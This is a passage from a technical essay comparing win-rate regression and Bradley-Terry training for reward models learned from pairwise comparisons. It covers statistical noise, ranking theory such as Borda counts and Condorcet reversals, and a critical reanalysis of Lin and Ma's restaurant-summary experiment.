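|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
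| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Potash and colleagues' dataset has 71,840 pairs for roughly 30,000 passages, so the average passage has only about five opponents. Five comparisons provide very little information about a passage. One with a true win rate of 70% has a 16% chance of winning two or fewer, which makes it look worse than average, and a 17% chance of winning all five.

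Noise in the test set also limits how low a model's RMSE can go. If every test item had a true win probability of 0.7 and five comparisons, a model that correctly predicted 0.7 each time would still have an RMSE of about 0.20.

The formula assumes that each comparison has a new, randomly chosen opponent. Five votes on the same pair reduce the noise from disagreement between annotators, but they involve only one opponent, so they give a less precise estimate of an item's win rate than five votes against different opponents. When an item is compared once with every other item in its group, the choice of opponents adds no randomness, so the formula slightly overstates the noise.

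Scores from labels of single items have a similar problem. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) split the ten yes-or-no labels for each argument into two random halves, and the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.42.

The loss should usually give more weight to items with more comparisons. Cross-entropy on separate labels does this automatically, so an item with 50 comparisons counts ten times as much as an item with five. This is often too much, because no model captures everything that makes an item good, and more comparisons can't reduce the resulting error. For example, if true win rates differ from the best possible predictions with a standard deviation of 0.15, then at $p=0.7$ the item with 50 comparisons should get only about 2.4 times the weight of the item with five.

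The targets themselves can also move towards one half when there is little evidence. A simple rule is

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{W_i+a}{M_i+2a},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of wins and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $a=1$, five wins out of five give 0.86, while 48 out of 50 give 0.94. The second item now ranks higher, as it probably should. This is the same arithmetic as Glickman's pseudo-games, applied to an item's whole record and not to one pair.

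Shrinkage is useful when win rates are used directly to rank items, but it can be harmful when they are training targets. For items with a true probability of 0.7 and five comparisons, the average target after shrinkage is 0.64, and a network will learn to predict 0.64 no matter how many such items it is trained on. Without shrinkage, the individual targets are noisier but correct on average, and the network can average out the noise over many similar items. Weighting is therefore usually safer for training.

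### Other scores from the same comparisons

A raw win rate counts a win over the best item the same as a win over the worst. It also includes no measure of uncertainty and doesn't use the item's text. Other methods correct some of these problems while still producing one number per item.

Habernal and Gurevych used PageRank, which was designed to rank web pages by the links between them. They drew an arrow from the more convincing argument in each pair to the less convincing one, and treated ties as arrows in both directions. Each argument's PageRank is split equally among its outgoing arrows, so a high PageRank means that an argument is unconvincing. PageRank takes account of opponents' strength, because losing to an argument with few wins raises the loser's PageRank more than losing to one that beats almost everything.

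However, PageRank values are unevenly spaced. With the usual settings, the four restaurant summaries get 0.13 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.45 for D. The order matches the win rates, but the three equal gaps have become 0.04, 0.07 and 0.21, so the two weakest summaries are hard to tell apart. The values in a group also add up to 1, so their average depends on the group's size. Either property might help explain why Potash and colleagues found win rates to be better regression targets than PageRank.

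Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, replaced PageRank with Gaussian process preference learning. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here functions that turn the features of a text into a score $f$. Before seeing any labels, it assumes that texts with similar features have similar scores. The labels then update these scores according to

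$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(x_i)-f(x_j)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model from 1927, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but assumes normally distributed noise in the judgment of each item.

This gives each text an estimated score and an uncertainty. Unlike a raw win rate, the score of an argument with few comparisons can draw on evidence from similar arguments. Simpson and Gurevych compared the method with PageRank on small artificial examples. In one, three arguments formed a cycle, and a fourth argument beat a fifth but met none of the others. PageRank placed both the fourth and the fifth below the three in the cycle, although no comparison connected the two groups. The Gaussian process put the fourth above the fifth and, only weakly, above those in the cycle. A raw win rate would give the fourth argument a 1, which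 is overconfident after a single comparison.

Their experiments on the UKP corpus also show how much the choice of target can matter. They trained one support vector machine, a standard regression method, on PageRank scores and another on scores inferred from the pairs with the Thurstone formula. On unseen topics, the first had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the reference ranking and the second had 0.63, even though the reference ranking itself came from PageRank. The full Gaussian process did slightly better, at 0.65 to 0.67. The experiments didn't include win rates, so they don't show whether training on win rates would have worked as well as training on the Thurstone scores.

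A simpler way to correct for opponents is to fit a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone score to each item separately, without using its text, and then train a regression model on those scores. A win over a strong opponent then raises the score more than a win over a weak one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Chatbot leaderboards easily have enough data, and one had over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Typical datasets for training reward models have too little, because each answer appears in only one comparison, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers.

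If each answer appears in only one comparison, every win rate is 0 or 1, and win-rate regression with cross-entropy becomes ordinary classification of answers as winners or losers.

Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons from each judgment by showing annotators several items at once, often four, and asking them to choose the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices rank the items in five of the six possible pairs, leaving undecided only the pair that was chosen as neither best nor worst. An item's score is the number of times it was chosen as best minus the number of times it was chosen as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared.

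The score runs from −1 to 1, and adding 1 and then dividing by 2 turns it into a win rate. For the four restaurant summaries, this gives 1 for A, 1/2 for B and C, and 0 for D, which are their win rates when the undecided pair counts as a tie. Best-worst scaling saves labor, but because it produces win rates, it doesn't correct for strong or weak opponents. The five comparisons also come from one person's reading of the same four items, so they carry less information than five independent ones.

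Win rates need a separate correction for careless annotators. Habernal and Gurevych used a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. Gretz and colleagues weighted each vote by how well the annotator usually agrees with others, a simpler method that works equally well for win rates.

### The cost of comparisons

Comparing all pairs soon becomes expensive. The UKP corpus has 1,052 arguments and 16,927 pairs, for which Habernal and Gurevych collected about 85,000 labels. About 3,900 people took part over eight weeks, and the work cost $5,520 including pilot studies, or roughly $5 per argument. Comparing every argument with every other, regardless of topic, would have required 552,826 pairs and cost about $180,000 at the same price per label.

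Dividing the items into groups therefore saves most of the labeling cost. With 30 items per group, each group needs 435 comparisons, and the total cost grows only in proportion to the number of groups. Larger groups become affordable if annotators judge only a sample of the pairs. For 100 items, giving each one ten random opponents takes 500 comparisons instead of 4,950, but at $p=0.7$ the standard deviation of the win rates rises from about 0.05 to 0.14.

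For training, a fixed number of comparisons is often better spread over many items, with only a few comparisons each. A thousand items with five comparisons each and a hundred items with 50 each both need 5,000 labels, but the thousand items cover a wider range of texts. The extra items should preferably come from new groups, because Lee and colleagues' bounds on prediction error contain a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, however many answers each prompt has. The test set needs many comparisons per item, since otherwise noise in the targets will hide differences between models.

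Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of labels needed compared with choosing them at random. Simpson and Gurevych repeatedly added labels for the two pairs about which their model was least certain. The Gaussian process reached 70% accuracy after 100 labels, while neither of the two other models they tested got there with 400. This strategy suits methods that account for which items were compared with each other, but it can distort raw win rates, because an item compared mostly with others of similar quality will win about half the time, however good it is.

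## Do the two methods rank items in the same order in theory?

If annotators compare every pair of items equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit and a list of win rates rank the items in the same order. This holds even when their choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The orders can differ when some items face weaker opponents than others, or when one network has to score all the items.

### Why the orders agree

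Suppose that training can adjust each item's score freely, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons with $j$ that $i$ won. For one pair, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $s_i$ is $\sigma(s_i-s_j)-p_{ij}$, the predicted share minus the observed share. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero for each item, so

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item $i$ in one round against all the others, and the right side is the number it wins on average. The fit therefore matches every item's average total, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

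These totals determine the order. If $s_i$ is greater than $s_j$, then under the model $i$ is more likely than $j$ to beat any third item, and more likely than not to beat $j$. Item $i$ then has more predicted wins than $j$, so it must have more observed wins.

The total on the right is the item's Borda count, named after a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Dividing it by the number of opponents gives the win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training orders items by Borda count, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof that leaves out regularization. The original theorem allows a ridge penalty, so it also covers data without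 finite best-fitting scores, like the comparisons of the four restaurant summaries.

The two losses have even more in common than this. Let $W_i$ be the number of wins for item $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $z_i$ the raw output of a win-rate model that predicts $\sigma(z_i)$. Collecting terms, the total cross-entropy losses are

$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\sum_i W_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\log\left(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}\right),$$

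$$L_{\text{win}}=-\sum_i W_i z_i+\sum_i M_i\log\left(1+e^{z_i}\right).$$

Both losses depend on the comparison results only through each item's number of wins. The only other information Bradley-Terry training uses is which items were compared, which appears in the second term of its loss. Win-rate regression replaces all of an item's opponents with a single imaginary one whose score is 0.

### Uneven opponents

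Whether the two methods rank items in the same order can depend heavily on which items are compared with each other. Suppose four items have Bradley-Terry strengths of P = 4, Q = 4, R = 2 and S = 1, and annotators choose exactly as the model predicts. They compare only P with Q, Q with S, and R with S, equally often and enough times to make sampling noise negligible. P wins 1/2 of its comparisons against Q, Q wins 4/5 against S, and R wins 2/3 against S.

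| Item | Strength | Opponents | Observed win rate | Win rate against all three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | Q | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Q | 4 | P and S | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| R | 2 | S | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| S | 1 | Q and R | 0.27 | 0.24 |

R has the highest observed win rate because it was compared only with the weakest item. But P would beat R two times in three. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs wouldn't help, since R's win rate would stay at 0.67.

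A Bradley-Terry fit recovers the strengths. Q is $\log 4$ (1.39) above S, R is $\log 2$ (0.69) above S, and P has the same strength as Q. P is therefore 0.69 above R, which gives it a 2/3 chance of beating R, although no annotator compared the two.

This prediction relies entirely on the model. With four items and three linked pairs, the scores can reproduce any three observed shares exactly (unless one is 0 or 1), so we can't tell from the data whether the model is wrong about P and R. The fit would be just as good if people preferred R to P. A few direct comparisons of P and R would test the prediction.

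Giving each item randomly chosen opponents avoids the problem, because no item then has systematically easier comparisons. If the comparisons already exist and there are enough of them, a developer could instead fit the Bradley-Terry model and calculate each item's expected win rate against the whole group. These expected win rates, shown in the last column, are better regression targets than the observed ones.

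### A third item can reverse the order

Even with a balanced comparison design, both methods can rank an item below one that it usually beats. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 90%, and X beats Z in 55%. X wins most of its comparisons against each of the others. But the win rates are 0.575 for X, 0.65 for Y and 0.275 for Z, so both methods put Y first.

The Bradley-Terry fit reaches this order by getting all three pairs wrong:

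| Result | Observed share | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Y beats Z | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| X beats Z | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Each prediction is off by about 0.15, but the errors cancel for every item. For example, X's predicted win rate is 0.15 too low against Y and 0.15 too high against Z.

If the developer removes Z, only the comparison of X and Y remains, and both methods put X first, although nothing about X or Y has changed. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, a rule that avoids such reversals satisfies "independence of irrelevant alternatives". An item that wins a majority against every other item is a Condorcet winner. The Borda count can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives and can rank another item above a Condorcet winner.

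Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people choosing a color. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red gets seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so red comes first, even though three of the five people like blue best and blue would win if green were removed.

A developer looking for a compromise might reasonably prefer red, because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is last for two people. Similarly, Y's large lead over Z may be real evidence that Y is good, but this evidence depends on which other items happened to be in the group.

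In a balanced design where choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, adding or removing an item changes the other items' win rates but not their order. Their order can reverse only if the data depart from the model.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate items easily produce such data. Suppose a group has two answers, X and Y, and X beats Y 60% of the time. The developer then adds a copy of Y with a typo. X beats the copy 65% of the time, since the typo makes little difference. But Y beats the copy 90% of the time, because the typo is the only difference between them and judges can easily see it. X now has a win rate of 0.625 and Y has 0.65, so adding the copy has moved Y into first place.

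The Bradley-Terry model can't fit this pattern, because it would predict from the two results against X that Y beats the copy only 55% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call a voting rule "clone-consistent" if adding a near-copy of an option can't change the winner.

Exact duplicates can change the order too. Suppose the group in the X, Y and Z example contains three identical copies of Y, which split their comparisons with one another evenly. X's win rate rises to 0.588 and each copy's falls to 0.575, so X comes first. This could easily happen when a language model generates the candidates, because it often produces almost the same answer several times. Developers can remove near-duplicates before collecting comparisons, or count a cluster of similar opponents as one when calculating win rates.

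### Cycles

With cyclic preferences, no order agrees with every majority. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, all three items have equal Bradley-Terry scores and equal win rates. The fitted Bradley-Terry model then predicts an even split for each pair, although the true split is two to one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this is a problem for RLHF. Small random differences in training will give one item a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning may then push the language model to produce that item almost every time. They propose that the model instead choose at random, using a "maximal lottery". This is a set of probabilities that no other set beats in an expected majority vote. For an even cycle of three items, it gives each a probability of 1/3.

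When the majorities differ in size, the methods do produce an order, but not necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The win rates are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B. This gives the order A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The order A, B, C would contradict only one.

A reward model that gives each item a single number cannot represent a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A joint classifier, which takes both items as input, can represent one, but the cycle is lost if the developer converts the classifier's predictions into win rates, as Zhang and colleagues did with driving videos.

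Gleize and colleagues found very few cycles in their debate evidence, so cycles may not be the main concern in practice. Even without a cycle, the majority's favorite can place second, as it does in the example of X, Y and Z.

When each pair has several votes, counting majority decisions instead of individual votes fixes the problem in that example. X then has a win rate of 1, Y 1/2 and Z 0, and Bradley-Terry training on the majority labels gives the same order. In general, using majority decisions ranks every item in the majority's order if the majorities contain no cycles or ties. However, the labels no longer show how close each vote was.

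### What a win rate averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people disagree, an item's Borda count equals its average percentile across annotators. An item's percentile for one annotator is the share of items that this person ranks below it. If half of the annotators rank an item first and the other half rank it last, its Borda count is therefore about 1/2.

Percentiles don't measure how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant slightly annoys the majority and is extremely valuable to the minority, but comparisons record only that most people preferred something else.

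They also tested this with artificial data. Each item was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. An item below 0.8 was worth $a$ to everyone, and an item above 0.8 was worth $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability. An item at 0.9 has a higher average value than one at 0.79 but a lower Borda count (0.50 compared with 0.89). The scores from Bradley-Terry training closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

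Items with a higher average value also have a higher Borda count if each item's value varies between people independently and with the same distribution, apart from its average. Without a condition like this, no method can recover the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose there are two populations in which everyone values one item at 0. In the first, half of the people value a second item at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between the two items, so their comparisons are identical.

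### Counting wins

In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) study how well counting wins ranks items, without assuming a particular model of the comparison probabilities. They define the correct order by each item's chance of beating a random item, so the target is again the Borda count. They assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the results are independent.

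The difficulty depends on the gap in this chance between the last item that should make the top $k$ and the next one down. If there are $n$ items with an average of $M$ comparisons each, counting wins finds the correct top $k$ with high probability when the gap is at least some constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{M}}.$$

They also prove that no method can do this reliably when the gap is below a smaller constant times the same quantity, even if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. A more sophisticated method can therefore improve on counting by at most a constant factor. Recovering the whole order requires every gap between neighboring items to be large enough.

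However, the constants in the guarantee and the lower bound are far apart. With 100 items and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 7,400 comparisons per item to limit the chance of error to 1 in 10,000. The lower bound rules out reliable ranking only below about nine comparisons per item. So this result supports counting wins in principle but is little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

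Shah and Wainwright also ran simulations with 500 items, comparing win counts with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data. Counting always found the top 125 items when the gap met their condition. Spectral MLE did so when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, but it often failed when the data came from a mix of two populations with opposite preferences or included one item that beat the best quarter and lost to everything else.

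In these simulations, every pair had the same number of comparisons, so an exact Bradley-Terry fit would have ranked the items in the same order as the win counts. Spectral MLE's failures must therefore come from how it estimates the scores, and are not evidence against Bradley-Terry training.

### Losses that don't maximize accuracy

Ranking by Borda count is different from getting as many pairs right as possible. In the example of X, Y and Z, the order Y, X, Z agrees with 62% of labels on average, while X, Y, Z agrees with 68%. So even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't always maximize pairwise accuracy.

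Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, studied this problem for search results. They call a training loss consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error, which here is the total weight of the preferences that the ranking contradicts. Finding the order with the lowest error is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Computers can efficiently minimize convex losses such as the Bradley-Terry loss. If such a loss were consistent, minimizing it would therefore solve the NP-hard problem efficiently, which almost all computer scientists think is impossible.

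Duchi and colleagues show that the usual convex losses on pairs can fail even under a strict "low-noise" condition. If $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, the condition requires $i$'s margin over $k$ to be at least the sum of $i$'s margin over $j$ and $j$'s margin over $k$.

For example, suppose A beats B by 6 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 1 and A beats C by 510 to 490. The margins are 2, 8 and 20, so the data meet the condition, and the best order is A, B, C. But the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.05 for A, 0.64 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. The many close results between A and C keep their scores nearly equal, while B's 9-to-1 record against C raises its score well above both. Win rates also put B first, at 0.65 to A's 0.51. The error is small here because B, A, C contradicts 497 of the 1,020 labels, only two more than A, B, C.

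This example depends on some pairs being compared more often than others. In a balanced design, the low-noise condition makes the Borda order agree with the majority preference on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry fit gets the order right.

Duchi and colleagues propose combining the preferences for each query before training. One option is to score each item by its share of wins against each opponent, averaged over opponents, and train on these scores. This is close to win-rate regression, except that it gives every opponent equal weight, however many comparisons there were. With a suitable loss, training is consistent with the order of the combined scores. They leave the designer to judge whether those scores reflect what people want.

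Another option is to keep the pairs but train only on the difference between the votes for each side. A pair that splits 60 to 40 becomes a single preference with a weight of 20, instead of two opposing preferences. With a suitable convex loss, this minimizes the ranking error whenever the average preferences contain no cycles. It would put X first in the example of X, Y and Z. Both options need many judgments for each query, because the theory assumes that the combined preferences become accurate as data accumulate.

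### Shared networks and sparse data

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, uniformly chosen pairs and a freely adjustable score for every item. A reward model meets none of these conditions. Its network uses the same weights for every item, and its training data are usually sparse.

The algebra of the two losses still holds, because $s_i$ and $z_i$ can be the outputs of a network. What changes is the condition at the minimum. If $\hat W_i$ is the number of wins that the model predicts for item $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the Bradley-Terry condition becomes

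$$\sum_i(\hat W_i-W_i)\nabla_\theta s_i=0.$$

The model now has to match only certain combinations of the items' wins, rather than each item's wins. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of features and one feature is length, the predicted winners must have the same total length as the observed winners. Win-rate regression with cross-entropy gives the same condition with $z_i$ in place of $s_i$, but it predicts wins against the imaginary opponent. The two methods can therefore weight features differently and produce different orders, even in a balanced design. Within a single group, the two orders should usually be close, because the second terms of the two losses have almost the same shape when win rates are near one half.

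Differences between prompts can make the two methods' rankings diverge further. Suppose people prefer longer and more accurate answers, but some prompts call for much longer answers than others. Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the typical length for that prompt cancels out. But a win-rate model whose only input is the answer's length can't account for whether 200 words is long for that prompt.

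If typical answer length varies as much between prompts as answer length does within them, and accuracy is unrelated to length, a linear regression will give length half its proper weight. For example, if an answer's extra length should raise its win rate by 10 percentage points and its mistakes should lower it by 7, the regression estimates these effects as 5 and 7, so it wrongly ranks the answer below a shorter, more accurate one. A flexible network that also takes the prompt as input can learn what length is typical for it and avoid the error.

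Sparse data alone doesn't introduce a bias. If a developer draws pairs at random from a language model's answers to the same prompt, each answer has only one opponent, but the network's prediction still approaches the answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn answer from that model. A third item can therefore still cause reversals, and the comparison group is the language model's usual answers. Changing the language model changes that group and may change the ranking.

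Systematically uneven opponents are a more serious problem, because shared weights can spread the error to new items. Suppose answers from a new chatbot mostly face answers from a weak old one. Win-rate regression learns to associate the new chatbot's style with winning, so it gives high scores to any text in that style. More data of the same kind only strengthens this association. Bradley-Terry training can correct for the weak opponents if enough comparisons link the different kinds of answers and the model's assumptions are roughly right.

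Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows, even when comparisons are sparse. The proof requires a fixed numerical representation of each prompt and answer, a true reward that varies smoothly with that representation, and training that comes close to the lowest possible loss.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the model scores highest. The paper divides the model's error into one part from limited data and another from the network's inability to represent the true reward. Regret also depends on how clearly people prefer the best answer. If the squared error in the estimated rewards falls by a factor of 100, the bound on regret falls by a factor of only 4.6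 in general, but by nearly 100 when the best answer is almost always clearly preferred.

The bound is weak for inputs with many dimensions. At a smoothness of 2 on the bound's scale, halving the main error term takes 128 times as many comparisons with ten dimensions and $2^{52}$ times as many with 100. Reward models work with far less data, so they must benefit from structure that the theory leaves out. Both guarantees also assume that a single true reward explains people's choices, which rules out cycles and the example of X, Y and Z.

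## Why did win-rate regression cut error more clearly than it raised accuracy?

In theory, the two methods can rank items differently, but the theory doesn't predict which will do better, so they have to be compared experimentally. Lin and Ma did this on restaurant summaries. Win-rate regression reduced RMSE by about 30% with both of the language models they tried, but it raised accuracy with only one.

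### The experiment

Lin and Ma wanted to generate advertising copy from customer reviews, so they needed a reward model for attractiveness. They decided against using star ratings, because a rating covers the whole visit while a review may discuss several dishes. Instead, GPT-3.5 produced both the summaries and the labels. They sampled 3,622 restaurant reviews from Yelp, used a keyphrase extraction tool to find aspects such as "steak", and prompted GPT-3.5 to describe each aspect attractively in at most 30 words. (When their prompt asked for a "summary" instead of a "description", the results were monotonous.)

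GPT-3.5 then compared summaries of the same aspect. After Lin and Ma removed cycles, they had 22,602 comparisons for training, 408 for validation and 1,292 for testing.

They fine-tuned two small language models, BART-base and DeBERTa-v3-base, with each method.

| Language model | Method | Pairwise accuracy | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Siamese network | 66.25% | 0.52 |
| BART | Win-rate regression | 66.25% | 0.37 |
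| DeBERTa | Siamese network | 65.09% | 0.54 |
| DeBERTa | Win-rate regression | 69.50% | 0.37 |

### Order and scale

Lin and Ma expected regression to have the lower RMSE because it was trained on win rates. But the size of the gap surprised them, because the Siamese network's outputs also went through a logistic function, which kept them between 0 and 1. That function doesn't determine where in the range the outputs fall, because a Siamese network's scores have no natural zero.

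Suppose two models score the four restaurant summaries as follows:

| Summary | Win rate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 100% | 83% |
| **RMSE** | | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Model 1 orders every pair correctly but has the higher RMSE, because it gives even the worst summary a score of 0.90. Model 2 wrongly ranks C above B, but its scores stay close to 0.5, so none of its errors is very large.

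Recalibration can remove all of Model 1's error. A curve that turns 0.99 into 1, 0.97 into 2/3, 0.95 into 1/3 and 0.90 into 0 makes the predictions exact and leaves the order unchanged. Even the best straight line reduces the RMSE to 0.09. For Model 2, a recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores can at best give B and C the same value of 1/2, which leaves an RMSE of 0.12. (These curves use the correct answers. A real test would fit the curve on validation data and measure the error on test data.)

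Two sets of predictions can also have the same squared error but rank the options very differently. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2021) gives an example with four options whose costs are 0, −5, 2 and −3. One model predicts 0, −11, 5 and −6, which exaggerates the costs but ranks the options correctly. Another predicts 0, 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the option with the lowest cost as the highest. The squared errors add up to 54 in both cases.

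Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the squared error in a way that helps to explain the experiment. Let $e_i$ be the error for item $i$, $\bar e$ the average error in its group and $n$ the size of the group. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2+\bar e^2.$$

The last term measures whether the group's scores are too high or too low on average. For Model 1, the average score is 0.95 but the average win rate is 0.50, and this offset accounts for 64% of the squared error. Win-rate regression trains on both terms, but Bradley-Terry training and pairwise accuracy don't depend on the offset.

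Learning the right average doesn't necessarily help a model rank. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the last term on HelpSteer, a set of chatbot responses that people rated for helpfulness. Leaving the term out gave slightly higher pairwise accuracy at both model sizes, 0.761 against 0.753 for the larger model and 0.742 against 0.734 for the smaller.

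In Lin and Ma's experiment, the two BART models had identical accuracy, so their difference in RMSE probably comes mostly from scale. An offset shared by all of a model's outputs could easily be large enough to produce that difference. If annotators compare every pair in groups of four summaries and there are no cycles, a model whose outputs are all very close to 0.86 has an RMSE of 0.52. Tiny differences between those outputs could still put two-thirds of the pairs in the right order.

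A fairer comparison would recalibrate the Siamese network before measuring RMSE, but Lin and Ma don't report one. Without it, the lower RMSE shows that regression's raw outputs are closer to win rates, which is useful, but it doesn't show that regression learned more about what makes a summary attractive.

### Comparison with a constant

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a model that predicts 0.5 for every summary has an RMSE of at most 0.5. The Siamese networks did worse than this, with RMSEs of 0.52 and 0.54. Recalibration could therefore have lowered their RMSE even if it had ignored their scores.

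Regression's RMSE of 0.37 is harder to interpret. In a fully compared group of four without cycles, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and always predicting one half gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+0.167^2+0.167^2+0.5^2}{4}}=0.37.$$

This is the same RMSE as regression's. The constant does better in larger groups, because fewer of the win rates are close to 0 or 1. If each summary has $M$ opponents, its mean squared error is

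$$\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6M}.$$

The first term comes from real differences between summaries, and the second from the random draw of opponents, which no model that scores one summary at a time can predict. Even an ideal model that predicted each summary's exact rank among all possible summaries of that aspect would still have the error from the second term. The table shows the RMSE of the constant and of this ideal model, assuming that the judge always follows one fixed order and that groups form at random.

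| Group size | Always predicting one half | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

An RMSE of 0.37 would therefore be modestly better than predicting a constant in groups of three, no better in groups of four and worse in groups of ten. Lin and Ma don't report their group sizes, so we can't tell whether 0.37 is good. But they released their dataset, so calculating the constant's RMSE should take only a few lines of code.

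The number of comparisons gives some indication of the group sizes. About 20% of the 3,622 reviews, or roughly 720, went into the test set. If each produced at least one summary, the average test summary took part in at most 3.6 of the 1,292 comparisons. This could mean that the groups had four or five summaries each, or that there were a few large groups and many summaries with no opponents and therefore no win rate.

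The training set has 3.5 times as many reviews as the test set but 17.5 times as many comparisons, so the average training summary appeared in about five times as many comparisons as the average test summary. This suggests that many of the comparisons came from aspects that many reviews share.

Noise in the test win rates may explain why both regression models had an RMSE of 0.37 even though DeBERTa ordered more pairs correctly. As a rough estimate, if predictions and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, raising accuracy from 66.25% to 69.50% in groups of four would reduce a well-calibrated model's RMSE by only about 0.01, which rounding to two decimal places could hide. At this level of accuracy, RMSE depends far more on the scale of the predictions than on small improvements in their order.

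### Is the accuracy gain real?

The reported accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,292 test pairs: 856 for each of the two BART models, 841 for the DeBERTa Siamese network and 898 for the DeBERTa regression model. Three arbitrary percentages would all match this closely only about once in 500 times, so Lin and Ma almost certainly measured accuracy on all 1,292 pairs.

The gain with DeBERTa is therefore 57 pairs, or 4.4 percentage points. If the pairs were independent and the two models made unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the difference would be

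$$\sqrt{\frac{0.695\times0.305}{1292}+\frac{0.651\times0.349}{1292}}=0.018.$$

The gain is about 2.4 times this, and chance would produce a difference at least as large about once in 60 experiments.

But neither assumption holds. Both models faced the same pairs and probably made many of the same mistakes, which makes the gain more convincing. For example, if they disagreed on only a quarter of the pairs, the gain would be 3.2 standard errors. However, the pairs share summaries, so a model that overrates one bad summary may get several comparisons wrong. If the 1,292 pairs contain only as much information as about 430 independent pairs, the original 2.4 standard errors fall to 1.4.

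To account for this, one could repeatedly draw random samples of whole aspects, with all their comparisons, and measure how much the gain varies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly sample whole prompts, and also training runs, because training involves randomness too. In their experiments, two models with the same configuration but different random seeds disagreed about the order of 15% to 19% of pairs. On a test set of 1,292 pairs, a 17% disagreement rate would mean disagreeing on about 220 pairs. If each run were equally likely to be right about each of those pairs, the difference in accuracy between the runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

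This by itself would be too little to explain a gain of 4.4 points. However, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used different language models and data, so training may have been less stable in Lin and Ma's experiment. Lin and Ma report a single result for each combination of language model and method and no repeated runs, so we don't know how much their results would vary between runs.

It is also unclear how the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, was chosen. The paper reports "the best results" on the test set from a search over five learning rates. Elsewhere it says that the model that did best on the validation set was chosen, so "the best results" could simply mean the test results of those models. The appendix makes this harder to resolve, because it gives the reward model's learning rate as 0.00002, which isn't one of the five values.

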